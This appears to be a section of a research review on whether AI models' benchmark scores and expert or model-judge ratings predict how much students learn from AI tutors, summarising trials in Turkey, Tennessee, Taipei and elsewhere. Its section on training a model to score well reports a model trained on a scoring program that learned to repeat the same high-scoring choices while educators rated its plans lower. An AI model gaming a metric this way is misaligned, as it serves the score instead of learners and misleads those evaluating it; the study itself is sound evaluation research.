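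They do suggest that the choice matters less than a buyer might think, at least for an hour of GRE tutoring with models like these. One question on the test is worth 3.7 points. If the real spread is 0.6 points, a typical difference between two tutors is a small fraction of a question, however well exam scores predict it. If the spread is 1.9 points, choosing well could be worth a question or more. Detecting a 2-point difference between two tutors would take about 1,050 students per tutor, over six times as many as the study had. At Handshake's rate of $50 per session, paying the participants alone would cost $105,000.

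The prompt might matter as much as the model. In an early pilot with 326 quantitative sessions, students gained 14.3 points when the AI tutors had short prompts and 8.9 when they had detailed ones. Two later tutors showed the opposite pattern. Opus 5's students gained 18.8 points with detailed prompts and 15.3 with short ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's students gained 19.2 with detailed prompts and 14.7 with short ones. None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment, and the later groups didn't all take part at the same time. But some of the differences are larger than the gap between the best and worst tutors in the main study, so different prompts might well have produced a different ranking.

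### Answering exam questions with a model's help

Chang and colleagues took 396 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, so that a model's score could be compared with people's results on the same material. The questions covered three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral reasoning. For their main study, they recruited 650 people online and gave each person either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants first answered a few questions alone, then answered others while chatting with the model. They earned ten cents for each correct answer and couldn't copy and paste the question into the chat.

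The table shows the share of correct answers when the model worked alone and when people could use it straight away.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
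| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

The models' scores differed by 25 points on average when the models worked alone. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used them, and to 5 points in a second version of the experiment where people tried each question before asking the model.

The model with the higher score was still the better assistant. In the table, people with GPT-4o did better than people with Llama in all five subjects. The 9-point gap may understate GPT-4o's advantage, because the people who got Llama happened to do about three points better without help. Compared with people's unaided answers, GPT-4o added about 20 points on average and Llama about 8, a difference of 12 points.

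The gap was smaller partly because people rarely asked the question as the exam does. Users repeated the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Many left out information needed to solve the problem. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, usually after a prompt that differed from the original question.

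People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and more often with Llama, which made more of them. Using a weaker model can therefore be less of a disadvantage than its score suggests if people know enough to notice its errors, but students learning a subject for the first time often won't.

The researchers also compared results question by question. The correlation between a model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45. If people had matched the model's accuracy on each question, the correlation would have been about 0.9, with random error keeping it below 1. So knowing which questions a model can answer is a poor guide to which questions people will answer correctly with its help. This correlation is across questions, so it doesn't show whether the exam ranks models correctly, and an experiment with only two models can't establish that.

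*ChatBench* measures how well people answer questions with a chatbot open. Participants never took a later test without it, so the study can't show whether they learned anything. Both models it used are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, which would bring people's scores closer to the models' scores when they answer alone.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a wider gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what might be causing them and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or their usual sources of help, mostly web searches.

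Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right kind of care in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%. This 16-point difference almost disappeared when people used the models. None of the three model groups got more than 44.2% right, and none differed reliably from the control group. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, a lower rate than the control group's.

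Users left relevant details out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds of the time, but users often didn't include it in their final answer.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions chosen to match the ten scenarios. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but people using it were right less than 20% of the time on the matching scenario. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. They did better, and how often they named the right conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

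The comparison with tutoring is limited because participants made decisions with the model available, and no one tested what they had learned. The exam comparison also used only three models, all from 2024, so it mostly shows which scenarios were hard, not which model was best. Missing information might also be less of a problem in tutoring. In *StudentBench*, the software gave the tutor every question from the first test and the student's answer, so students didn't have to describe their own weaknesses. But a student who asks a chatbot about homework is in much the same position as the medical participants, because the chatbot has only the information the student thinks to mention.

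### Professional work

Studies of people at work have compared more models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no model. Experts graded their work from 0 to 7. Merali compared the models by how much computing power developers had used to train them, which tends to rise with exam scores.

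On analysis and writing tasks, the work models did alone improved by half a grade for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored 5 to 6 or higher. People working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without one. So people improved on the weaker models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. Each year of model progress still cut the time per task by about 8%.

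Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, had a different result. It also used 13 models, and a tenfold increase in computing power raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Better models can therefore improve people's work, but how much seems to depend on the task. A translator can perhaps use a good draft almost unchanged, while a consultant has to combine the model's suggestions with other material.

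*The RealHumanEval* (2024) gave programmers different models and measured how fast they worked and how many tasks they finished. They finished the fewest tasks with the model that had the weakest benchmark scores and the most with GPT-3.5, which had the strongest. But large differences in benchmark scores often corresponded to differences in the programmers' work that were too small to detect. Similarly, in *ChatBench*, benchmark scores ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them.

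The law trial by Schwarcz and colleagues used a more efficient design. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with the legal research tool Vincent AI and two without AI. Comparing each student's work across conditions removes much of the variation that made *StudentBench* so imprecise. Both tools improved the students' work, but Schwarcz and colleagues found that o1-preview led to some invented facts or cases, while work done with Vincent contained about as many as work done without AI. Vincent looks up legal sources before it answers, so this difference may come more from access to sources than from the model's ability.

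A tutoring study could use the same design, but a student who has learned algebra from one tutor can't unlearn it before meeting the next. Each tutor would therefore have to teach a different topic, and the researchers would have to vary which tutor taught which topic.

The translation study also found that less skilled translators benefited four times as much from better models as more skilled ones. Students are usually beginners in what they are studying, so model quality might matter more for them than for the experienced professionals in Merali's later study. But the translators were graded on work they did with a model's help, and a beginner who relies heavily on a better model may produce better work without learning more.

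## Classroom trials of AI tutors

In a trial at a large high school in Turkey, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two tutors that run on the same model. Their results were quite different, which suggests that a model's exam scores don't settle how well it teaches.

### One model, two prompts

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions during the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam without a computer. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to practise with one of the two tutors, or with only their notes and textbook.

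Both tutors ran on GPT-4 and had the same chat window. GPT Base had a short prompt containing the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. GPT Tutor had a much longer prompt, with instructions to ask what the student had tried, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution. This prompt also included the correct solution and a list of likely mistakes, both written by teachers. For a problem about a line parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0, one listed mistake was taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

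| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower on the exam than those without AI, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as those without AI. Both versions used GPT-4 and differed in their prompts, which don't change the model's score on MMLU or GPQA, so these benchmark scores can't explain why only GPT Base did harm.

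GPT Tutor had no clear effect. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of 0.08, so the tutor may have helped or harmed students slightly.

### Would a better solver have done less harm?

The researchers asked GPT Base, which used GPT-4, for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had the solutions in its prompt and rarely made mistakes. The longer prompt therefore both stopped the model from giving answers away and made it as accurate as a stronger solver would have been without the solutions.

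An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, helps to separate the two. It estimates how GPT Base's effect on each problem varied with *L*, the share of its answers with faulty reasoning, and *A*, the share with only an arithmetic slip. In percentage points, the estimates are

$$\text{effect on practice} = 36.2 - 44.8L - 49.2A$$

$$\text{effect on exam} = -3.5 - 2.9L - 9.9A$$

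On average, *L* was 0.42 and *A* was 0.08, which gives a gain of about 13 points in practice and a loss of about 5.5 points on the exam. A model that never made a mistake, with *L* and *A* both zero, would raise practice scores by 36 points, nearly three times as much, but would reduce the exam loss by only about two points, to 3.5.

The estimate for a perfect solver has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the data are also consistent with no harm. Still, solving skill clearly affected how well students did with help, but there is little sign that it affected what they learned.

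Bastani and colleagues think most students were copying. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were following the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" A more accurate model would have given the students who copied more correct answers. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers.

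### Changing the exercises around the tutor

If copying is the problem, a school could also change the exercises so that copying doesn't help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried this with more than 6,000 pupils at 20 middle schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. The pupils spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice program the researchers commissioned for the project. Some pupils had an AI tutor that offered a first step and talked them through their mistakes, while others saw only a worked solution after a wrong answer. A mastery rule also required some pupils to give three correct answers in a row before they could move on. Under this rule, a pupil who gets one answer from the tutor without understanding it still has to solve the next question.

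The researchers randomly assigned both features and which of two topics each pupil practised. A test about a week later covered both topics, so the researchers could check whether pupils did better on the one they had practised.

The mastery rule alone led pupils to practise more, but they remembered no more a week later. On the first exercise, pupils with the rule but no AI answered 4.6 more questions than pupils with neither, and the share who got three right in a row was 29 percentage points higher. But they gave only 1.2 more correct answers, so some of them may have reached the streak by luck or repetition.

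The AI tutor slowed pupils down but helped them recover from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a wrong answer, though they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of them correctly answered the test question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of pupils who had the rule without the tutor. The difference, about 0.06 standard deviations, could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on the topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something and the groups were otherwise alike.

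Without the mastery rule, the AI tutor had almost no effect on later test scores. That fits the idea that pupils learn more from a tutor when they have a reason to understand its explanations, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave all students the same chatbot and varied only which exercises each student got. The trial took place in 2025 at ten high schools in Taipei, in a five-month Python course that led to a government-endorsed certificate. Half of the students worked through a fixed sequence of exercises from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise from four levels.

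The algorithm estimates where a student started, how quickly the student learns and how far they are likely to get. After each exercise, a language model assesses how many serious attempts the student made and how good their questions to the chatbot were. The algorithm then updates its estimates, simulates many possible sequences of upcoming exercises, and picks the one that should lead to the best performance. It gives the student the first exercise in that sequence.

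The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participating students, after researchers excluded some for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The paper equates this gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate."

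The chatbot's exam scores can't explain this gain either, since both groups had the same chatbot. Model quality could still matter in such a system, because the algorithm relies on a model to judge each student's efforts. That skill resembles the difficulty estimation and diagnosis in the tests of separate tutoring skills more than anything in GPQA.

### AI tutors compared with classes and human tutors

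Most other trials compare a single AI tutor with another way of teaching. The best known is the Harvard physics trial by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, in which an AI tutor did better than an active-learning class. Each undergraduate had one lesson in class and another from an AI tutor built for the course, in randomised order. According to *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), an outside re-analysis, the trial's headline claim was that the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class.

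The class was a demanding comparison. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught", with a format its teachers had refined over many rounds. But students took the test right after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later. The tutor's creators also ran the trial. A student alone with a tutor can spend as long as they like on a hard step, which a class can't offer everyone, so some of the benefit might not depend on the model.

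Google tested LearnLM, its model for tutoring, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools that use the mathematics platform Eedi. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages and could edit it before the pupil saw it.

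| Share of pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question after the help, same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because the question was new and pupils answered it alone. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranges from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The companies that made the tutor and the platform ran the trial. An expert checked LearnLM's work, so the trial does not show how well it would tutor alone.

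The human tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with no changes or only trivial ones. Of the 926 messages they changed in any way, 44% had a problem with pacing, such as asking another probing question when the pupil was getting frustrated or already understood. A later review of the changed messages found five factual errors. So by the tutors' judgement, most of LearnLM's faults would have remained even if it had scored higher in mathematics. LearnLM also had less to work out than a tutor usually does, because its prompt included the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

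In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported a larger effect from a trial of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone. After eight weeks of teacher-led use, pupils' mathematics scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher. The company describes this as more than a year of typical progress, which means pupils there normally gain less than that in a year. Stronger pupils benefited most.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the gains from teacher-guided practice with a chatbot at 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations. Their examples include a trial in Nigeria where teachers guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. A teacher who leads the session can make sure that every pupil uses the chatbot to practise.

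### AI tutors as part of ordinary courses

The results are less impressive where schools added a tutor to existing lessons and left it to students to consult it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, a tutor that the education nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4. Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools, in the same Tennessee district as the NUMI trial. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo during daily remedial math lessons. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which often included other practice software.

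Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, and 0.08 more in the second year. Many left the remedial lessons when their scores improved, which lowers these averages. For pupils who stayed for the whole second year, the implied gain is 0.14. Khan Academy advised on the platform and supplied data, but the funding came from elsewhere.

The trial tested the exercises and Khanmigo together, so it can't isolate what Khanmigo added. Comparison with other research suggests that it added little. The gain was about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice, within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 found in a separate study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor. Among the pupils who had Khanmigo, progress was greater for those who mastered more skills, but not for those who chatted with it more, once the researchers took the number of skills into account.

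The worst result for an AI tutor comes from a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several disciplines at a large public university in the United States. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, randomised access to a tutor built into the course. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Grades fell more for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

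Participation in the university's online course system also fell, by 0.90 standard deviations, and by about as much in the full sample. The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. If so, it could have answered every question correctly and still done harm, because students might have skipped the reading or discussions they used to learn from. Unlike an unaided test, final grades often include coursework and participation, so students' understanding may have fallen less than their grades did.

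### Unguided use that helped

GPT Base harmed students, but access to an ordinary chatbot had the opposite effect in an experiment that Contractor and Reyes ran at Middlebury College. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. About half could use any AI model they liked, and had GPT-4o open in a browser tab. The others had to rely on sources such as Google and Wikipedia.

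Everyone then took a test without AI, and the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. On another test about a week later, they still had about three-quarters of that lead. Some of them had broken the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the difference.

GPT-4o solves problems better than GPT-4, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. In Turkey, students were supposed to learn by solving the problems, so those who copied the answers missed the practice. At Middlebury, the chatbot could do some of the writing without replacing the reading. Students who could use it spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and looking for information, and they most often asked it to explain a concept. Students who used AI mainly to explain things or work alongside them kept their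 gains on the later test, while those who mostly had it write for them produced better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

### When students don't ask

Khanmigo's main problem was that pupils seldom used it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year to their exercise records. Nearly all (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

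Most of the messages contained little mathematics. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer. About 9% were off-topic, including requests for jokes and an essay on the history of pizza. The remaining 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that asks short questions will get short replies, so the bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign.

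Low use also makes it harder to compare models in a trial. Suppose one model would raise scores by 0.30 standard deviations a year if pupils consulted it after every mistake, and a better model would raise them by 0.40. If the benefit is proportional to use, and pupils consult either model after only 17% of their mistakes, the gains shrink to about 0.05 and 0.07, and the difference between the models falls from 0.10 to 0.017. By the same calculation as for *StudentBench*, a trial would need about 1,600 pupils per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, and about 54,000 for a difference of 0.017. Researchers running a trial of ordinary size would probably miss the difference, even if one model was much better for the pupils who used it.

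Making a tutor easier to open may not make pupils use it more. In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default, but pupils wrote to it no more often than before. Khan Academy later redesigned the tutor to join in during practice, because pupils hadn't been seeking its help.

NUMI already did this in the same school district, starting a walkthrough after a pupil's first mistake and after some later ones. Pupils with the tutor and the mastery rule therefore went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs in the first exercise, and about 42% of them typed at least one message containing some mathematics. Some of this use may have been due to novelty, since pupils used NUMI for a single lesson, compared with up to two years for Khanmigo.

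A better model might raise use somewhat, if pupils found its replies more helpful and came back. But pupils who never open the chat can't find out how good the replies are. In Taipei, all the students had the same chatbot, and further analysis suggested that the adaptive exercises worked by keeping students more engaged. The students who asked GPT Base for answers showed that more use doesn't always mean more learning.

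### What the trials can show about exam scores

The table compares the trials. Effects are in standard deviations unless stated otherwise, and a dash means there is no comparable figure for use.

| Trial | Tutor and design | Compared with | Measured use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | GPT-4, plain prompt | No AI | Mostly asked for answers | −0.19 |
| Turkey | GPT-4, with hints and solutions | No AI | More messages per problem | −0.01 |
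| Tennessee, NUMI | AI help with a mastery rule | Same program and rule, no AI | 2.3 walkthroughs in the first exercise | +0.06, uncertain |
| Taipei | Chatbot, adaptive exercises | Same chatbot, fixed exercises | – | +0.15 |
| Harvard | Tutor built for the course | Active-learning class | Tutor taught the whole lesson | Median gain more than doubled |
| Britain | LearnLM, checked by people | Human tutors | Chat opened after a mistake | +0.11, uncertain |
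| Sierra Leone | Gemini, led by teachers | – | – | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Exercises with an optional tutor | Usual remedial lessons | Messages in 17% of sessions with a mistake | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| US university | Tutor built into the course | Same course without it | Course participation fell by 0.90 | −0.37 (final grades) |
| Middlebury | GPT-4o, unguided | Web sources, no AI | 68% used AI | +0.27 |

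These effects can't be used to rank the tutors. A short test on the day's topic usually shows a larger effect than a broad mathematics test at the end of a year, so Middlebury's 0.27 and Khanmigo's 0.06 aren't directly comparable. LearnLM also faced a harder comparison, with expert human tutors, than the Middlebury students with AI, who were compared with students using a search engine.

Results may also depend on who ran the trial. Two of the positive results came from Google, and the Harvard and Taipei researchers tested their own systems. Khanmigo, which outsiders evaluated, did much worse. But Bastani and colleagues also built the tutors they tested, and reported that one did harm and the other had no benefit. A tutor's designers may set it up more carefully than a school would, in which case the benefit would be real but other schools might not get it.

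The Turkish trial shows that a model's exam score does not by itself determine how much students learn from it. Changing GPT-4's prompt moved students' exam results by 0.18 standard deviations. The best estimate of the real spread among the 12 AI tutors in *StudentBench* was about 0.04, although the data also fit a spread of up to 0.12, and the two studies calculate standard deviations differently. A school that already has a reasonably good model might therefore gain more from a better prompt or better exercises than from a newer model.

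None of these trials gave similar students different models with the same prompt and lessons, so none rules out that a better solver would teach better. Any relationship between the ten results and the models' exam scores could just as easily come from differences in the students' ages, the subjects or the tests. Several trials also gave the tutor a solution or a diagnosis in advance, or had a person check its replies. This help reduces the advantage a stronger solver would have, so these trials can't show how much that advantage would matter for a student who brings their own homework to a chatbot.

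*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-4 and studies that used ChatGPT-3.5, although ChatGPT-4 does much better on reasoning benchmarks. The paper suggests that the tasks in these studies rarely needed more than ChatGPT-3.5 could do. That would fit the argument that the benefit of problem-solving skill levels off once a model can solve the students' own problems. But the two sets of studies also differed in many other ways, which could have hidden a real advantage for ChatGPT-4.

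A trial could test this directly by giving an older and a newer model to similar classes, each with both a plain prompt and a hinting one. It would show whether the newer model taught better, and whether that depended on the prompt. The difficulty is size. Students in the same class tend to have similar results, so a trial that assigns whole classes needs more students than one that assigns individuals. With *m* students per class and a correlation of *ρ* between classmates' scores, the number has to grow by a factor of

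$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the two models would then take about 4,500 students per model, for a total more than nine times that of the Turkish trial. Controlling for students' earlier grades would reduce this number, perhaps greatly, but the trial would have to finish before the newer model was out of date.

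## Whether ratings of tutoring quality track learning

A trial that large is too slow and expensive to run for every new model, so researchers usually ask experts or a model judge to rate the tutoring instead. Unlike exam scores, these ratings are based on the tutoring itself, but very few studies have checked whether students learn more from higher-rated tutors.

### How few studies measure learning

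Adak and colleagues recorded which parts of the tutoring process each of their 88 studies covered.

| What the study includes | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation of the teaching | 77 | 87.5% |
| Any later result for the learner or the task | 34 | 38.6% |
| Every step from estimating what the student knows to a later result | 9 | 10.2% |
| A measured learning gain in people | 10 | 11.4% |
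| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1.1% |

In the nine studies that include all the steps, the tutor estimates what the student knows, uses the estimate to choose its next move and follows an explicit teaching strategy, and the researchers report a later result. That result need not be learning, and only one of the nine, the Taipei trial of adaptive exercises, measured learning in people. In another, Borchers and Shou's test of adaptivity, no student received the models' advice, so even the 38.6% seems too high.

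Adak and colleagues warn against reading these shares as failure rates. Some of the 88 studies are about simulating students or estimating what they know, and contain no claim that anyone learned. But of the 34 that report a later result, only ten measured human learning.

All ten studies also evaluated the teaching in some way, but to test whether these ratings track learning, researchers need to compare several tutors with different ratings. Three of the ten, the Harvard, Taipei and Tennessee trials, each tested a single AI tutor. One result in the review is a reason for caution. A system called Ruffle&Riley engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant advantage in short-term learning.

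### Direct help and exam results

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, looked for a link between how a model tutors and how well students later perform. They used conversations from an introductory AI course at an American university, where 203 students could consult GPT-4o-mini during seven programming assignments. The model's only general instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Students took the three exams without the model.

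The researchers gave each of 14,637 replies a level from 0 to 4. Replies at level 0 offer no real help, those at level 1 ask the student to try, those at level 2 give a hint, those at level 3 explain an approach that the student still has to apply, and those at level 4 provide a complete solution. The researchers call this the scaffolding level, but a high level means the model did most of the work, so the scale runs opposite to MathTutorBench's scaffolding score.

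GPT-4o-mini also classified the replies. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 replies and agreed on 95% of them. The model matched their final labels on about 75% of the half set aside for testing. In most of its mistakes, it confused explanations with full solutions.

By the model's count, 55% of the replies were complete solutions and 40% were explanations. Hints and invitations to try made up 2.3% together.

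To see whether the level of help mattered for learning, the researchers first predicted each exam score from the student's earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent. These factors explained 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of help explained only one or two percentage points more, and none of the three improvements was statistically significant. More direct help went with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

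This result is observational, because nobody assigned students to more or less direct help. What a student types partly determines the reply. Requests for the model to write something had an average level of 3.72, compared with 3.38 for conceptual questions. A student who asks for finished code might be short of time or already understand the idea, and either could affect the exam score.

Adjusting for the kinds of messages helps with this problem but creates another. After a complete solution, students most often asked the model to write something else, and after an explanation they most often asked a conceptual question. If complete solutions lead students to request more of them and learn less, adjusting for the number of requests will hide part of the harm.

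The replies also varied too little for a good test. Hardly any student can have received mostly hints, so the data can't show what would have happened with a tutor that mostly gave hints. Every student used the same model, so the study can't compare tutors.

*StudentBench*, by Northcutt and colleagues, addresses the question more directly because it has both ratings and learning gains for the same AI tutors. Experienced GRE tutors compared the models' lesson plans without knowing which model had written them. A program also checked each conversation for six signs of good teaching, such as asking the student to explain. Claude Opus 5 showed the most of these signs, and the GRE tutors ranked its lesson plans near the top, but its students' average gain ranked tenth of 12. Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between the six signs and the gains is −0.01.

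The gains differed too little to test any predictor, so that result isn't evidence that ratings are useless. A clearer problem for the six signs is that the human tutors scored lower on them than every AI tutor, although their students gained about as much. The human tutors taught by voice, and some of the signs, such as a message of at least 140 words that contains part of a solution, suit typed chat better.

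### What teachers and students think of the same feedback

Students' reactions might be a better guide than experts' ratings, or at least a check on them. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a university course for learners of English, in which 1,899 students wrote 20,255 essay drafts. Three AI systems highlighted errors and explained them, and students could click "like" or "dislike" on each comment. Four experienced English teachers then rated 581 of the comments.

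The teachers gave liked comments an average of 4.12 out of 5 and disliked ones 3.83. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students were judging fundamentally different things.

The data don't quite establish that. Students clicked "dislike" only 45 times in the whole course, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The teachers also agreed only moderately with one another about overall quality. Teachers and students did both put the same system last. It filled in ready-made templates, which seldom explained why something was wrong, while the other two systems used GPT-4o to write comments. Teachers rated it about a point lower than the others, and students liked 90% of its comments, compared with 93% and 95% for the others. Teachers and students may therefore agree more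 about systems than about single comments, though the gap in likes could be due to chance.

About half of the students never opened the grammar feedback, and only 259 ever reacted to a comment. Likes also don't measure learning, since a student may like a comment because it makes an essay easy to fix, then repeat the mistake in the next one. The course had no tests before and after the feedback to show whether this happened.

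### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Researchers usually justify using a model as a judge by showing that it agrees with people. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a model judge and a subject expert scored the same 100 replies from 0 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.82. Both scored each reply by how many of the teaching points in an expert's answer it covered, and neither assessed whether students learned from it.

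Agreement also tends to be weaker on the qualities that seem closest to learning. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of mathematics tutoring with those of eight experienced tutors. The rank correlation was 0.79 for how caring a reply was but 0.54 for how useful it was, meaning whether it helped students find and correct their own mistakes. Disagreement among the tutors can't easily explain the lower figure, because their average ratings of usefulness were quite reliable (0.82).

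Raters may also respond to features that have little to do with teaching. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a model and found that assistants who wrote more tended to get higher ratings. The correlation was 0.50, but there were so few assistants that it could be due to chance.

Even strong agreement with experts says little about learning if nobody knows how well the experts' ratings predict it. Suppose the judge's ratings correlate with the experts' at *a*, and the experts' ratings correlate with learning at *b*. The correlation between the judge's ratings and learning can then be anything in the range

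$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.82, as in the programming study, and an assumed *b* of 0.3, the correlation between the judge's ratings and learning could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.79. If the judge's ratings add no information about learning beyond what they share with the experts' ratings, the correlation is *ab*, or about 0.25. But a judge could agree closely with experts and still rate tutors that teach slightly worse more highly if, when it disagrees with the experts, it tends to favour, say, long replies.

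### Training a model to score well

A rating can also stop being useful once developers train models to raise it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro plan five learning activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. For each activity, the model made five choices, such as how much support to give. A program scored how well each choice suited the learner, from −1 to 1. The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices.

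On the 30 cases where Gemini had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 people with education degrees, who didn't know which plans had changed, lowered their average rating from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

The program scored each activity separately, as if the learner never improved. The best-scoring plan therefore repeated the same choices five times, and the trained model produced such a plan in every case. A beginner who needed close guidance in the first activity would still get it in the fifth, even though good support should fade as the learner improves.

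Some of the drop probably has other causes. The trained model's explanations were shorter and no longer mentioned the particular learner. The original plans also came from Gemini, and the educators never rated the plans Qwen wrote before its training, although the program scored these about the same as Gemini's. The study didn't measure learning, so it shows only that a score can rise while experts' opinion of the teaching falls.

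### What ratings are good for

Ratings still have strong practical advantages. A model judge can grade thousands of replies soon after a new model comes out, while a study that measures learning, like *StudentBench*, takes far longer and costs more. Ratings can also catch obvious failures without a trial, such as a tutor stating a false formula or giving away the answer to a practice problem.

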